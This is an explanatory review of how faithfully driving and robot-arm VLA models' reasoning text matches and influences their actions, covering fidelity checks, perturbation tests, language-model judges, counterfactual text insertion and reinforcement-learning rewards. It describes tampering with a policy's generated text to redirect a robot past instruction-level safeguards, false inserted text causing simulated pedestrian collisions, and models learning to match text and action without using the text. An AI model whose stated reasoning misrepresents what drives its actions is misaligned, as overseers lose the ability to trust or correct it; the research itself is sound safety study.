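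Inventions are also hard to count. Mayumu and colleagues confirmed 98.1% of the lead vehicles that the texts named, but they accepted any vehicle ahead within 4 metres to the left or right, which includes much of the next lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example of an error this would miss, in which the text cites a lead vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that is actually in the adjacent lane. A keyword search also misses invented behaviour by real objects, such as a parked car that the text describes as overtaking. The automatic labels covered only automobiles, people, trailers and trams, so they could not confirm the colour of a traffic light. In the simulator, where the colour is known, ORION was right about only 54% of the red lights it mentioned within 10 metres.

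People can apply a more sensible standard. Yu and colleagues annotated 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the same family. A text passed if everything it cited to justify the manoeuvre was visible and correct, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons supported it. It did not have to mention bystanders. The annotators judged the text without using the trajectory, so a mismatch between the two could not affect their verdict. Fifty texts failed, 43 of them with a grounding error. Of the 75 texts about keeping to a lane, 61 passed, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary driving.

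### Turning words into measurements

To check text-action agreement, a researcher has to decide what motion counts as "stop" or "slow down". Mayumu and colleagues used these conditions:

| Stated action | Condition on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| Stop | Final speed below 0.5 m/s |
| Decelerate | Speed falls by more than 1.0 |
| Turn left or right | Car moves more than 1.0 m to that side |

Suppose the text is "stop for the pedestrian" and the planned speed falls from 6 to 3 m/s. The final speed is above 0.5 m/s, so "stop" fails. With the same trajectory, "decelerate for the pedestrian" would have passed, because the speed fell by 3 m/s.

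The second result depends on how one reads the threshold. The paper gives it as 1.0 m/s², a rate of deceleration, but compares it with a change in speed. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and losing 3 m/s over that time is an average deceleration of about 0.47 m/s². If the unit is right and the formula is wrong, "decelerate" fails too, because 0.47 m/s² is below the threshold.

The car in the "stop" result may in fact be stopping for the pedestrian, as the text stated, because if it keeps slowing at the same rate it will come to rest 6.4 seconds after the plan ends. How far ahead the model plans therefore affects how often its texts fail the check.

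In the study, 37.9% of the texts that stated a stop came with a trajectory that did not stop, and 31% of those that stated a deceleration failed. Statements about keeping to the lane or nudging sideways always passed. Average action fidelity was 49.6%. The paper emphasises an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, which is the average of action fidelity and entity fidelity. The source of the 49.6% is unclear, because all four published pass rates are above 60%. Other actions may have had much lower pass rates, or texts with no testable action may have counted as failures.

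The perfect score for nudges is also surprising. Manalu and colleagues took the runs in which a model's text specified left or right and checked whether the trajectory ended on that side. It did in 59 of 121 runs for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, about the rate expected by chance. For AutoVLA, another driving VLA, it did in 187 of 202. Mayumu and colleagues don't state the condition they used to check nudges. If it ignored direction, that would explain why every nudge passed.

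However, the test by Manalu and colleagues may be too strict on bends. Yu and colleagues describe a car whose text describes nudging left around a rubbish bin. The road curves right, so the trajectory ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the car moves from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the text states. Checking only the endpoint would therefore wrongly find a contradiction between the text and the motion.

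Road bends matter less for AutoVLA, whose paths for stated lefts and stated rights ended a median of 7.06 metres apart. For the two Alpamayo models, the gaps were 0.27 and 0.01 metres. If roads bend left as often as right, the effect of bends should roughly cancel out, so these small gaps are some evidence that the stated direction had little to do with the motion. But with so few runs, bends that shift the path by several metres could also hide a real nudge of half a metre.

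Speed raises similar problems, because the same phrase can mean different motions. At 8 m/s, "maintain speed to follow the lane" means holding steady, but just after a stop it means speeding up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the meaning depend on the current speed. They map both the text and the motion to sets of plausible actions and count agreement if the sets overlap. At 1 m/s or less, a car whose text is "slow down" also passes if it holds its speed. "Keep distance" means braking only if the car would reach the vehicle ahead within two seconds.

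They also average over distance instead of time. Averaging over time would let one long wait dominate the result, because a car produces 100 records while waiting ten seconds at a red light and only 20 in two seconds of cruising.

### Changing the seed and blurring the image

Alpamayo-R1 generates text partly at random, and a setting called the seed determines the random numbers it uses. Mayumu and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the seed, and on 88 clips the three texts were not all the same. They take this as a sign that the text does not follow from the model's understanding of the scene. That is possible, but a scene usually has several true descriptions, and different texts can give the same reason.

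Mayumu and colleagues also tested how the text and path change when the image is worse, which requires running the model again. They blurred the front camera's frames and covered a tenth of each with a rectangle to simulate bad weather or a failing sensor. The table shows the results for the 265 valid runs.

| | Path changed | Path unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 221 (83.4%) | 5 (1.9%) |
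| Text unchanged | 38 (14.3%) | 1 (0.4%) |

They label the 221 cases "faithful" and the 38 cases "silent failures", which they consider the most dangerous because anyone monitoring the text would not notice that the path had changed.

The first label is too generous, because the image is a common cause of both the text and the path. Text is also much less detailed than a path, so the second label may be too harsh. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" fits many slightly different trajectories, so it should stay the same if the blur shifts the path by 20 centimetres. The paper does not state how large a shift counted as a change.

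The text changed in 226 of the 265 blurred runs (85%), but chance could account for most of these changes unless the blurred runs reused the seeds of the clean ones, which the paper does not report. Each clip had three clean runs, which form three pairs. If one run differs from the other two, two of the pairs differ, and if all three runs differ, every pair does. The 88 clips whose texts varied therefore imply that between 59% and 88% of pairs differed without any blur. The paths also varied by chance, with an average spread of nearly a metre between two paths sampled from the same blurred images.

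*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) controlled for this by resetting the seed before each clean and perturbed run. It tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips with eight kinds of degradation, including noise, fog and darkness. The text changed in 16.9% of cases under light fog and in 52.7% under the heaviest noise. The perturbations differed from those in the earlier study, but the much lower rates suggest that the seed caused many of the changes found there. Resetting the seed does not remove chance entirely, since a tiny change to the image can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

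When the text changed, the path differed from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same. The paper defines this difference as the square root of the summed squared distances over all 64 points of the trajectory. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical difference per point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. Unchanged text thus usually went with a similar path, as one would expect if the text were accurate but coarse.

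The published figures imply that in about 15% of cases the path still moved by more than 5 metres on the paper's scale, or roughly 0.6 metres per point, while the text stayed exactly the same. Whether that is a fault depends on the scene, since a shift that matters little on an empty road matters a great deal beside a cyclist. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between text and path as correlational.

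### A criterion that penalises influence

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a formal criterion. For a perfectly faithful model, they argue,

*I*(*R*; *T* | *X*) ≈ 0

where *R* is the text, *T* the trajectory and *X* the input. The expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the text reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the scene. The idea is that a text grounded in the scene should add nothing to it.

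This fails for a model that samples its text and then acts on it. Suppose a lorry blocks the road with equal room on both sides. The model writes "pass left" in half of its runs and "pass right" in the other half, and the car always follows the text. Only two combinations occur, each with probability ½. If text and path were independent, each of these would have probability ¼. The information is

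*I* = ½ log₂(½ / ¼) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit

The criterion classes the model as unfaithful even though the text completely determines the path. If the model ignored its text and chose the path with a second coin toss, the information would be zero and the model would pass. A model that always writes the same text for the same scene also passes, whether or not it uses the text. For a text-first policy that samples its text, one should expect a positive value if the text has any influence.

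The study supports its use of information theory with a different result. When overall fidelity was at least 50%, the predicted path was on average 1.69 metres from the human driver's, compared with 2.28 metres when fidelity was lower. This suggests that a poorly matching text could be a useful warning sign. However, the result doesn't test the criterion, and complicated scenes may make both the text and the path worse.

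### Language models as judges

Keyword lists work poorly on free text because phrases as different as "move over" and "merge right" can describe the same manoeuvre. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge. Yu and colleagues give the judge the text, a list of positions and speeds along the path, worked examples and a scoring guide. The judge returns a score from 1 to 5, and 1 or 2 counts as a mismatch.

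Several judges were compared with human labels on the 100 texts that had passed the first check. In 26 of these cases, people had found that the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The rules in the first row of the table match about 200 phrases to measured motions. The last two judges also received the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

| Method | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
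|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |

Lane information mattered more than the choice of model. With lane data, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B did better than Opus 5.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, did without it. Most of the improvement came from no longer mistaking bends for sideways manoeuvres. The improved version also had a scoring guide and examples adapted to the lane data, so the data alone may not explain all of the improvement.

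The judge, Qwen3.5-4B, still made some errors. It rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. It also rejected a "keep distance" because the car sped up slightly, although the judge had no data on the vehicle ahead to determine whether the gap was closing.

A judge's verdicts are useful only if they match those of people on the same question. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

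*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each gave its verdicts at random, at its own usual rate. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues used the majority vote of three language models to check whether a text mentioned the critical object, which action it stated, what colour it gave for a traffic light and whether it contained anything invented. A person labelled 200 of the same texts, and agreement with the models was high, with a kappa of at least 0.949 on all four questions. The questions were fairly easy, and the prompt gave the models the object's true type and position.

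Judges agree much less when asked what a model's reasoning relied on. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied text-only models that had switched to a wrong answer after the researchers planted a hint. Three methods checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, keywords combined with a panel of language models in 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in 69.7%. One of the twelve models ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments.

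The disagreement was greatest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as a professor's. The combined method accepted 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, and their verdicts matched in 56.5%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537, so kappa is only about 0.06. Young attributes this to the methods measuring different things. Keywords detect any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

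Human labels also have limits. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one person labelled most of the 150 pairs and a second independently labelled only ten. For all ten, they agreed on whether the text matched the path. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, they agreed in 14 of 18 cases. A judge's F1 score of 0.82 may therefore overstate or understate its true performance.

### What failing and passing establish

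If the measurement is sound, a failed check shows that the explanation is wrong about the scene or the motion, but the text may still have influenced the car. For example, the word "stop" might make the car slow from 6 to 3 m/s when it would otherwise have held its speed. The text would then misdescribe a motion it helped cause.

Agreement between a robot's reasoning and its action does not show that the reasoning caused the action, so Foutter and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. AutoVLA's text predicted the side on which its path ended in 93% of runs, but AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path.

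## Replacing the text to see whether the action changes

To find out whether a policy's text has any influence of its own, a researcher can replace it, as in the example of "the road is clear" at the crossing. The images, the instruction and the record of recent motion stay the same, and the test compares two actions:

*a*(*c*, *x*, *z*) and *a*(*c*′, *x*, *z*)

Here *c* is the policy's own text, *c*′ is the replacement, *x* is the scene, and *z* is the set of random numbers that a policy such as Alpamayo uses to compute its trajectory. Both runs use the same seed, so any difference between the actions must come from the new text or from the way the researcher inserted it.

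### From language models to robots

Nguyen and colleagues, who ran a detailed test of this kind on driving VLAs, trace the method to two language-model studies from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted cues that pushed a model towards a particular answer. The cues shifted answers by up to 36%, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. A 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues, cited in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), suggests when to expect a change. On tasks that a model could not solve without written reasoning, forcing a wrong step into the reasoning changed the final answer to match. GPT-4 likewise depended on its written working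 for multiplication but not for addition. If robots are similar, their text should matter most when the images and the instruction do not already determine the action.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) adapts the cutting-short test to a robot arm. It forces a text-first policy to output an action *A*ᵢ after only the first *i* reasoning steps, and measures its distance from the action *A* produced after the complete text. A large distance suggests that the missing steps affected the action. The distance was notably small when the policy wrote no steps at all, probably because its base model, OpenVLA, had learned to act without any. The larger distances are therefore harder to interpret. If stopping halfway changes the action more than leaving out the whole text, some of the change may come from the interruption, which did not occur in training, rather than from the missing content.

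### Reinserting the model's own text

Nguyen and colleagues replaced complete texts instead of cutting them short. For the two Alpamayo models, they swapped the generated sentence for another and rebuilt the cache as if the model had written the new one. The action expert then used this cache together with the original image features. For ORION, they replaced all three answers that the model writes before it plans a path: a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a recommended action.

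Replacing the text might itself change the path, for example by splitting the words into slightly different tokens. To check, Nguyen and colleagues used the same procedure to replace each model's text with an identical copy. Neither Alpamayo model's predicted path changed. ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres at a three-second horizon, which they attribute to rounding errors on the graphics chip.

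With this control in place, a change in the predicted path can be attributed to the replacement text, but not necessarily to its meaning. The new sentences also differ from the old ones in length, vocabulary and style, and a network can respond to any of these.

### Shuffled words slowed ORION as much as the original

ORION drove faster when it was told to stop for a pedestrian, even though its text agreed with its driving better than that of the other two models. On an empty street in the CARLA simulator, it normally averaged 6.45 m/s. When Nguyen and colleagues kept telling it that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and that it should stop, it averaged 8.17 m/s.

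To find a text that did slow the car, they took one that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of a run. The predicted path at three seconds became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average. When they shuffled the words at random, destroying the grammar and meaning, the average reduction was 0.429 m. When they replaced every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on this route, the path became 0.846 m shorter, about twice the effect of the original text.

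Those figures come from a single run. The table gives averages over nine runs for the predicted path, and the car's average speed when it drove with each text. Negative values mean a shorter path.

| Inserted text | Change in path at 3 s (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text, reinserted | 0.000 | 6.45 |
| Text from a moment of braking | −0.426 | 5.43 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 | 5.41 |
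| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 | not reported |
| "Depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.232 | 8.18 |
| "Depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.716 | 3.53 |
| Pedestrian blocking the lane | +0.187 | 8.17 |
| Red traffic light | +0.220 | 8.18 |
| Instruction to accelerate | +0.172 | 6.35 |

The text from the moment of braking listed a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but its final answer was to maintain speed and follow the lane. When Nguyen and colleagues altered one answer at a time, the general description of the street mattered most. At many steps, they could change the list of objects and the recommended action without changing the effect.

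The text's length clearly affects the car's speed, since three copies of "depicts" sped the car up and 150 copies slowed it to little more than half its usual speed. The texts about the pedestrian and the red light were shorter than ORION's usual answers, so length alone may explain some of their unexpected effect. Length cannot explain everything, because a hand-written text about a distant car was nearly as long as the original and also lengthened the path.

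On a second, suburban route, shuffling the words reduced the effect from 0.310 to 0.240 m, so word order may have contributed there. But the texts that called for a stop lengthened the path on this route too. ORION's text influences its driving, but a passenger could not use the meaning of that text to predict or explain what the car does. ORION's training data also came from CARLA, so an unfamiliar environment is unlikely to explain these results.

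### Braking text and false reassurance in Alpamayo 1.5

The Alpamayo models write one sentence before each trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues replaced that sentence with an instruction to stop for a pedestrian, to stop for a stationary car, or to accelerate because the road was clear. No pedestrian or car was present. The table shows the average change, in metres, in the distance each model planned to cover in two seconds.

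| Inserted sentence | Alpamayo 1.5, urban route | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban route | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −0.043 |
| Stop for the car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −0.066 |
| Accelerate | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.051 |

All the changes are in the direction that the sentence called for, which is the reverse of what happened with ORION. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect in Alpamayo 1.5 as strong because it is large compared with the variation between steps. As braking, it is weak. A car that brakes steadily at *b* m/s² for *t* seconds falls behind by ½*bt*², so a loss of 0.346 m over two seconds corresponds to

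*b* = 2 × 0.346 / 2² ≈ 0.17 m/s²

This is far too gentle to stop for anyone. The effect grew when the car drove with the inserted text, because each new plan started from the lower speed the last one had produced. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 14.9 m behind its normal position with the pedestrian sentence and 20.1 m behind with the car sentence, about a third of the route. The instruction to accelerate made no clear difference over the same time.

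That instruction did matter on the suburban route. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 described nonexistent obstacles such as speed bumps and animals, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced that text with the sentence about a clear road, it finished all four. This result bears more directly on ordinary driving than the others do, because the text removed was the model's own. The car moved on without its false statements, so they had probably helped to keep it stuck.

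Nguyen and colleagues next put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted the same sentence about a clear road at every step. Without the insertion, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time.

- With a pedestrian near the kerb, it hit the pedestrian in four of four runs.
- With a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit the pedestrian in three of four.
- With a stopped car in the lane, the false sentence had no effect.

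They conclude that text can override vision when the obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the image. Four runs per condition are too few to distinguish the two pedestrian results. The difference between the pedestrian and car results is much clearer, but a car differs from a pedestrian in more than size, and the researchers did not vary size, distance and visual contrast separately. The experiment shows that false text can cause a collision, but not how conspicuous an obstacle must be for the images to override the text.

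NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real camera footage, but Nguyen and colleagues tested them on simulated images because the licence terms kept them from using real footage. The simulated images may have been harder for the models to interpret, so the text may have had more influence than it would on a real road. They therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits, though they expect the directions of the effects to hold.

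### Separating meaning from wording

Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on real footage, using 349 driving events from the dataset that supplies their normal input format. They also added a control that VLADriveBench lacks. For each scene they wrote a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, and subtracted its effect from the effect of the edit:

Δ = *D*(*a*(edit), *a*(own)) − *D*(*a*(paraphrase), *a*(own))

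*D* is the average displacement between two predicted paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, Δ is 0.5 m, which is the part of the shift that rewording alone doesn't explain.

Some edits removed the text or replaced it with dots. Others changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision sentence from another scene. For scale, the researchers also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives Δ in metres, except in the last row, which gives the full displacement. ORION's results come from a different dataset, DriveLM, because the model takes that kind of input.

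| Edit | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text removed | 0.178 | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Dots instead of text | 0.194 | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision rewritten | −0.018 | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

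ORION and AutoVLA responded more to missing or empty text than to a changed decision. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which agrees with the shuffled-word experiment. A second run of AutoVLA, on DriveLM, showed the same pattern. In that run, the text matched the side where the path ended in 93% of cases, but replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only 0.012 m further than paraphrasing did. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the stated decision.

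The Alpamayo-R1 results show why researchers shouldn't rely on one kind of edit. Rewriting the model's decisions showed that its actions clearly responded to their content, but negating the decisions had very little effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to all three changes of decision. Each change moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Nguyen and colleagues were therefore right that the model's text influences its path, and this influence was not due only to simulated images.

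Although text that contradicts the images can change the car's path, removing the text from Alpamayo 1.5 altogether changed the path hardly more than a paraphrase did. The text may therefore contribute little in ordinary driving, where it usually repeats what the images already contain. An intervention can show that text is able to change an action, which is a weaker claim than that the text explains a particular action on the road.

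Displacement also has no direction, so a value of 0.6 m could mean that the car followed the new text or that it moved somewhere else. When Alpamayo 1.5's own text gave a side for a manoeuvre, the side matched its path only about as often as chance would predict. The tests by Nguyen and colleagues measured direction, but only forwards and backwards. The two studies are compatible with a model whose text affects its speed more than its steering. One could test this by inserting "left" and "right" in the same scenes and recording the side on which each path ends.

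### Swapping the name of the object

Whether a robot arm succeeds or fails at a task is a clearer measure than a shift of half a metre. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new trace every ten simulation steps and computes the next ten movements from the image, the instruction and the trace. They replaced each object's name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They could apply this edit to the instruction, the trace or both.

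They ran 600 attempts under each of four conditions on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks.

| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | The same, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

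Comparing the last two rows tests whether the trace affects the robot's actions, because the wrong instruction and the starting positions were the same in both and only the trace differed. To get the correct trace, the researchers gave the policy the correct instruction and the current image, kept the text it wrote and discarded its movements. They then used the image, the wrong instruction and this text to compute the movements the robot carried out. Information about the intended task could reach the arm only through the trace, and success rose by 47.8 percentage points. The success rate rose on all ten tasks, but the gains ranged widely, from 3.3% to 90% for turning on the stove and only from 0% to 10% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

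If the trace merely repeated what the image showed, replacing it would have changed nothing, so the common-cause structure cannot fully explain DeepThinkVLA's results. Part of the gain may come from removing a misleading trace rather than supplying a correct one. The researchers would need to test an empty trace to separate the two effects.

Trinh and colleagues wrote down their analysis plan before running the condition with the restored trace. They predicted that restoring the trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, because they believed that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the robot goes for. Restoring it raised success by 47.8 points but left it 38 points below normal. Their hypothesis failed by the criteria they had set in advance, because a wrong instruction with a correct trace reduced success more than a correct instruction with a wrong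 trace. The robot evidently uses both texts, and it may also perform worse whenever they conflict. Without the written prediction, the 47.8-point gain might easily have been mistaken for proof that the trace almost entirely determines the robot's choice.

The relative influence of the trace and the instruction differs in other policies. Trinh and colleagues cite *TRAP* (2026), which tested a policy called GraspVLA with traces that did not match the instructions. GraspVLA completed the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction.

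They limit their claims to tasks in which language alone sets the goal. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks use the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image whether to turn on the stove or open a drawer. In the other three sets of LIBERO tasks, the scene narrows the options or the action is always the same. In an earlier round of measurements, swapping names in the trace lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others.

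Results from Shi and colleagues support this division. They blocked every route by which the instruction could reach the movements of π0.5, a policy that writes no reasoning. On LIBERO-Goal, it then succeeded 10.5% of the time, about what a robot would achieve by always performing the same one of the ten tasks. It still succeeded about 70% of the time on two of the other sets and 46% on the third. A test of reasoning text on the easier sets could therefore find almost no effect because the robot barely needs language there.

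The effect also depends on which content is changed. Trinh and colleagues tried six other edits, including shuffled sentences, random words and reversed directions, and none hurt performance as much as swapping object names. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting DeepThinkVLA's mistaken claims about what it was holding had little effect. DeepThinkVLA's trace seems to help select the object, but whether it also guides the movement is much less certain.

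### What can distort the result

In the DeepThinkVLA experiment, inserting the reasoning text introduced a formatting error. Special markers open and close the reasoning in the model's input. The researchers' saved text already contained these markers, and their program added them again, so every inserted trace had each marker twice. This affected only the two of the four conditions that used an inserted trace. The repeated markers contain no information about stoves or drawers, so they cannot explain why the robot returned to the intended task, but they could have made the gain larger or smaller.

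Trinh and colleagues checked this only once, at a single moment in a different set of tasks. Reinserting the policy's own trace changed its first movement by up to 0.024, while the largest component of that movement was 0.092. This change is not negligible, and they did not measure its effect on success over whole attempts. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by confirming that reinserted text produced the same internal state and path as the original before they tried any other text.

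Another risk is that a policy may react to a replacement because it is unlike anything in its training. A long string of "depicts" can show that meaning is unnecessary, but researchers can't use the size of its effect to judge how normal sentences affect the policy. They can reduce the risk by imitating the model's usual style, as Nguyen and colleagues did, or by borrowing a real sentence from another scene. The restored traces in the DeepThinkVLA experiment are better still, because the policy generated them from the current image.

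Swapping object names can produce nonsensical text, and a policy's response to it is hard to predict. Trinh and colleagues inspected five recordings of the robot trying to turn on the stove with a corrupted trace. In three, the trace named an object that was not in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on that instead. One of these traces told the robot to turn the knob on the cream cheese. Five recordings of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that the average loss of 20.8 points may combine a strong effect when the named object is present with almost none when it is absent.

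Even a natural sentence creates an unusual situation if it is false, because the text and the images normally agree. One way to avoid this is to choose a scene that permits two manoeuvres, such as the lorry with equal room on both sides, and to insert "pass left" and then "pass right". Neither conflicts with the images, and the path should change sides if the text affects it.

Strong visual evidence can also keep a model from using text that would otherwise influence its actions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and inserted five texts, which called for caution, an emergency stop, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. A driving model called OpenREAD planned nearly the same path each time. When the researchers masked the images, the paths began to separate, and they came closest to matching the texts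 when the record of the car's recent motion was also missing.

In the same experiment, Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change under any text, even with the images masked. This conflicts with the results of Nguyen and colleagues and of Manalu and colleagues. Their results cover many more situations, so a null result from one scene should not outweigh them. A path that stays fixed under every text and every mask is also a reason to check that the inserted text reached the network that computes the path. Alternatively, the text may have had no effect in this particular scene, and an average over hundreds of events can hide many such scenes.

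### A policy that follows its text also follows its errors

People who supervise a robot want its text to influence its actions so that they can rely on the text to explain a movement or rewrite it to prevent one. But this influence also means that a mistake in the text can cause a wrong action. Trinh and colleagues measured both effects with the same edit. A correct trace raised DeepThinkVLA's success by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong, and a wrong trace lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right.

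Mistakes in the text can arise without an attacker. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for animals that weren't there, and its own text appears to have helped keep it stopped. An attacker could do worse. Anyone able to change the text after a policy writes it but before it computes the action could redirect the robot without touching the camera or the instruction. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards, such as filtering commands or asking a person to confirm them, check the instruction but not the text the policy writes. Their experiments assume that an attacker can change this text and do not establish how often real systems would allow it.

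When a pedestrian stood in ORION's lane, between 50% and 72% of its texts, depending on the distance, mentioned something that was not there. A car that acted on these texts would brake and swerve for things that did not exist. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the loose connection between text and action makes ORION robust to such errors, but also means that its text cannot explain its driving.

False statements about pedestrians do not make ORION brake, but the length and vocabulary of its text still change its speed, as the repeated "depicts" showed. The text can disturb the driving even though it cannot explain it. A weak response to meaning is therefore not enough to make a policy robust, because the path should also stay the same when the text changes in ways that carry no meaning.

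Nguyen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the trade-off. Developers could detect false statements before the policy acts on them, or they could limit the text's influence only in decisions that affect safety. Under the second approach, text might make a car slow down but never make it ignore an obstacle in its path. Alpamayo 1.5 came close to this with the stopped car, when it did not act on the false sentence about a clear road. It failed with the pedestrians, where such a limit would matter most.

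## Training the text and the action to agree

A policy's text can explain its action only if the two are connected, and developers can try to strengthen that connection during training. Several groups now reward a model when its path matches its text. But matching is much easier to reward than the text's influence on the path, so a model may learn to make the two match without using the text to choose the path.

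### What imitation leaves out

A reasoning VLA first learns by imitation. For each recorded scene *x*, the dataset supplies a text *c* and a trajectory *a*, and training minimises

−log *p*(*c* | *x*) − log *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The summed loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the recorded text, and to the recorded trajectory given that text. While learning the trajectory, the model always receives the dataset's text, so it is not trained to act on text it has generated itself. The loss also doesn't compare the text the model generates with the trajectory it generates.

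In *Alpamayo-R1*, a driving model trained by imitation wrote at a stop sign that the car should slow down, stop and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA adds that such a model can learn the errors in its labels, and that training it to predict the next word does not force it to cite causes that are in the scene.

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs instead. The model generates several texts with trajectories for the same scene, and a reward function scores each attempt. In GRPO, the method used in the studies below, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

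*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Suppose the reward is 1 if text and path agree and 0 if they don't, and they agree in one of four attempts. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives an advantage of 0.75 for the attempt where they agree and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes outputs like the first more likely and outputs like the others less likely.

### Three rewards for Alpamayo-R1

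NVIDIA combined three rewards. One measures reasoning quality: a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 compares the generated text with the dataset's text for the same scene and scores how well the behaviour and causes match, from 0 to 5. NVIDIA argues that such models are better at judging explanations of driving than at writing them. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to reference answers applies here, because the system is rewarded for giving the expected reason whether or not that reason caused the car's action.

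To score agreement, a program translates the trajectory into meta-actions for speed and steering, extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares the two using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Text that the program can't interpret also gets 0, which discourages vague statements. The trajectory reward penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

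NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. The safety reward in the last row penalises unsafe trajectories.

| Training | Path error (ADE, m) | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Text-action agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
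| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning greatly raised the judge's score for the text, but the text and the path agreed less often than before, apparently because the path had not changed to match. Adding the agreement reward fixed this. The reasoning score still warrants caution because the same judge also supplied the reward.

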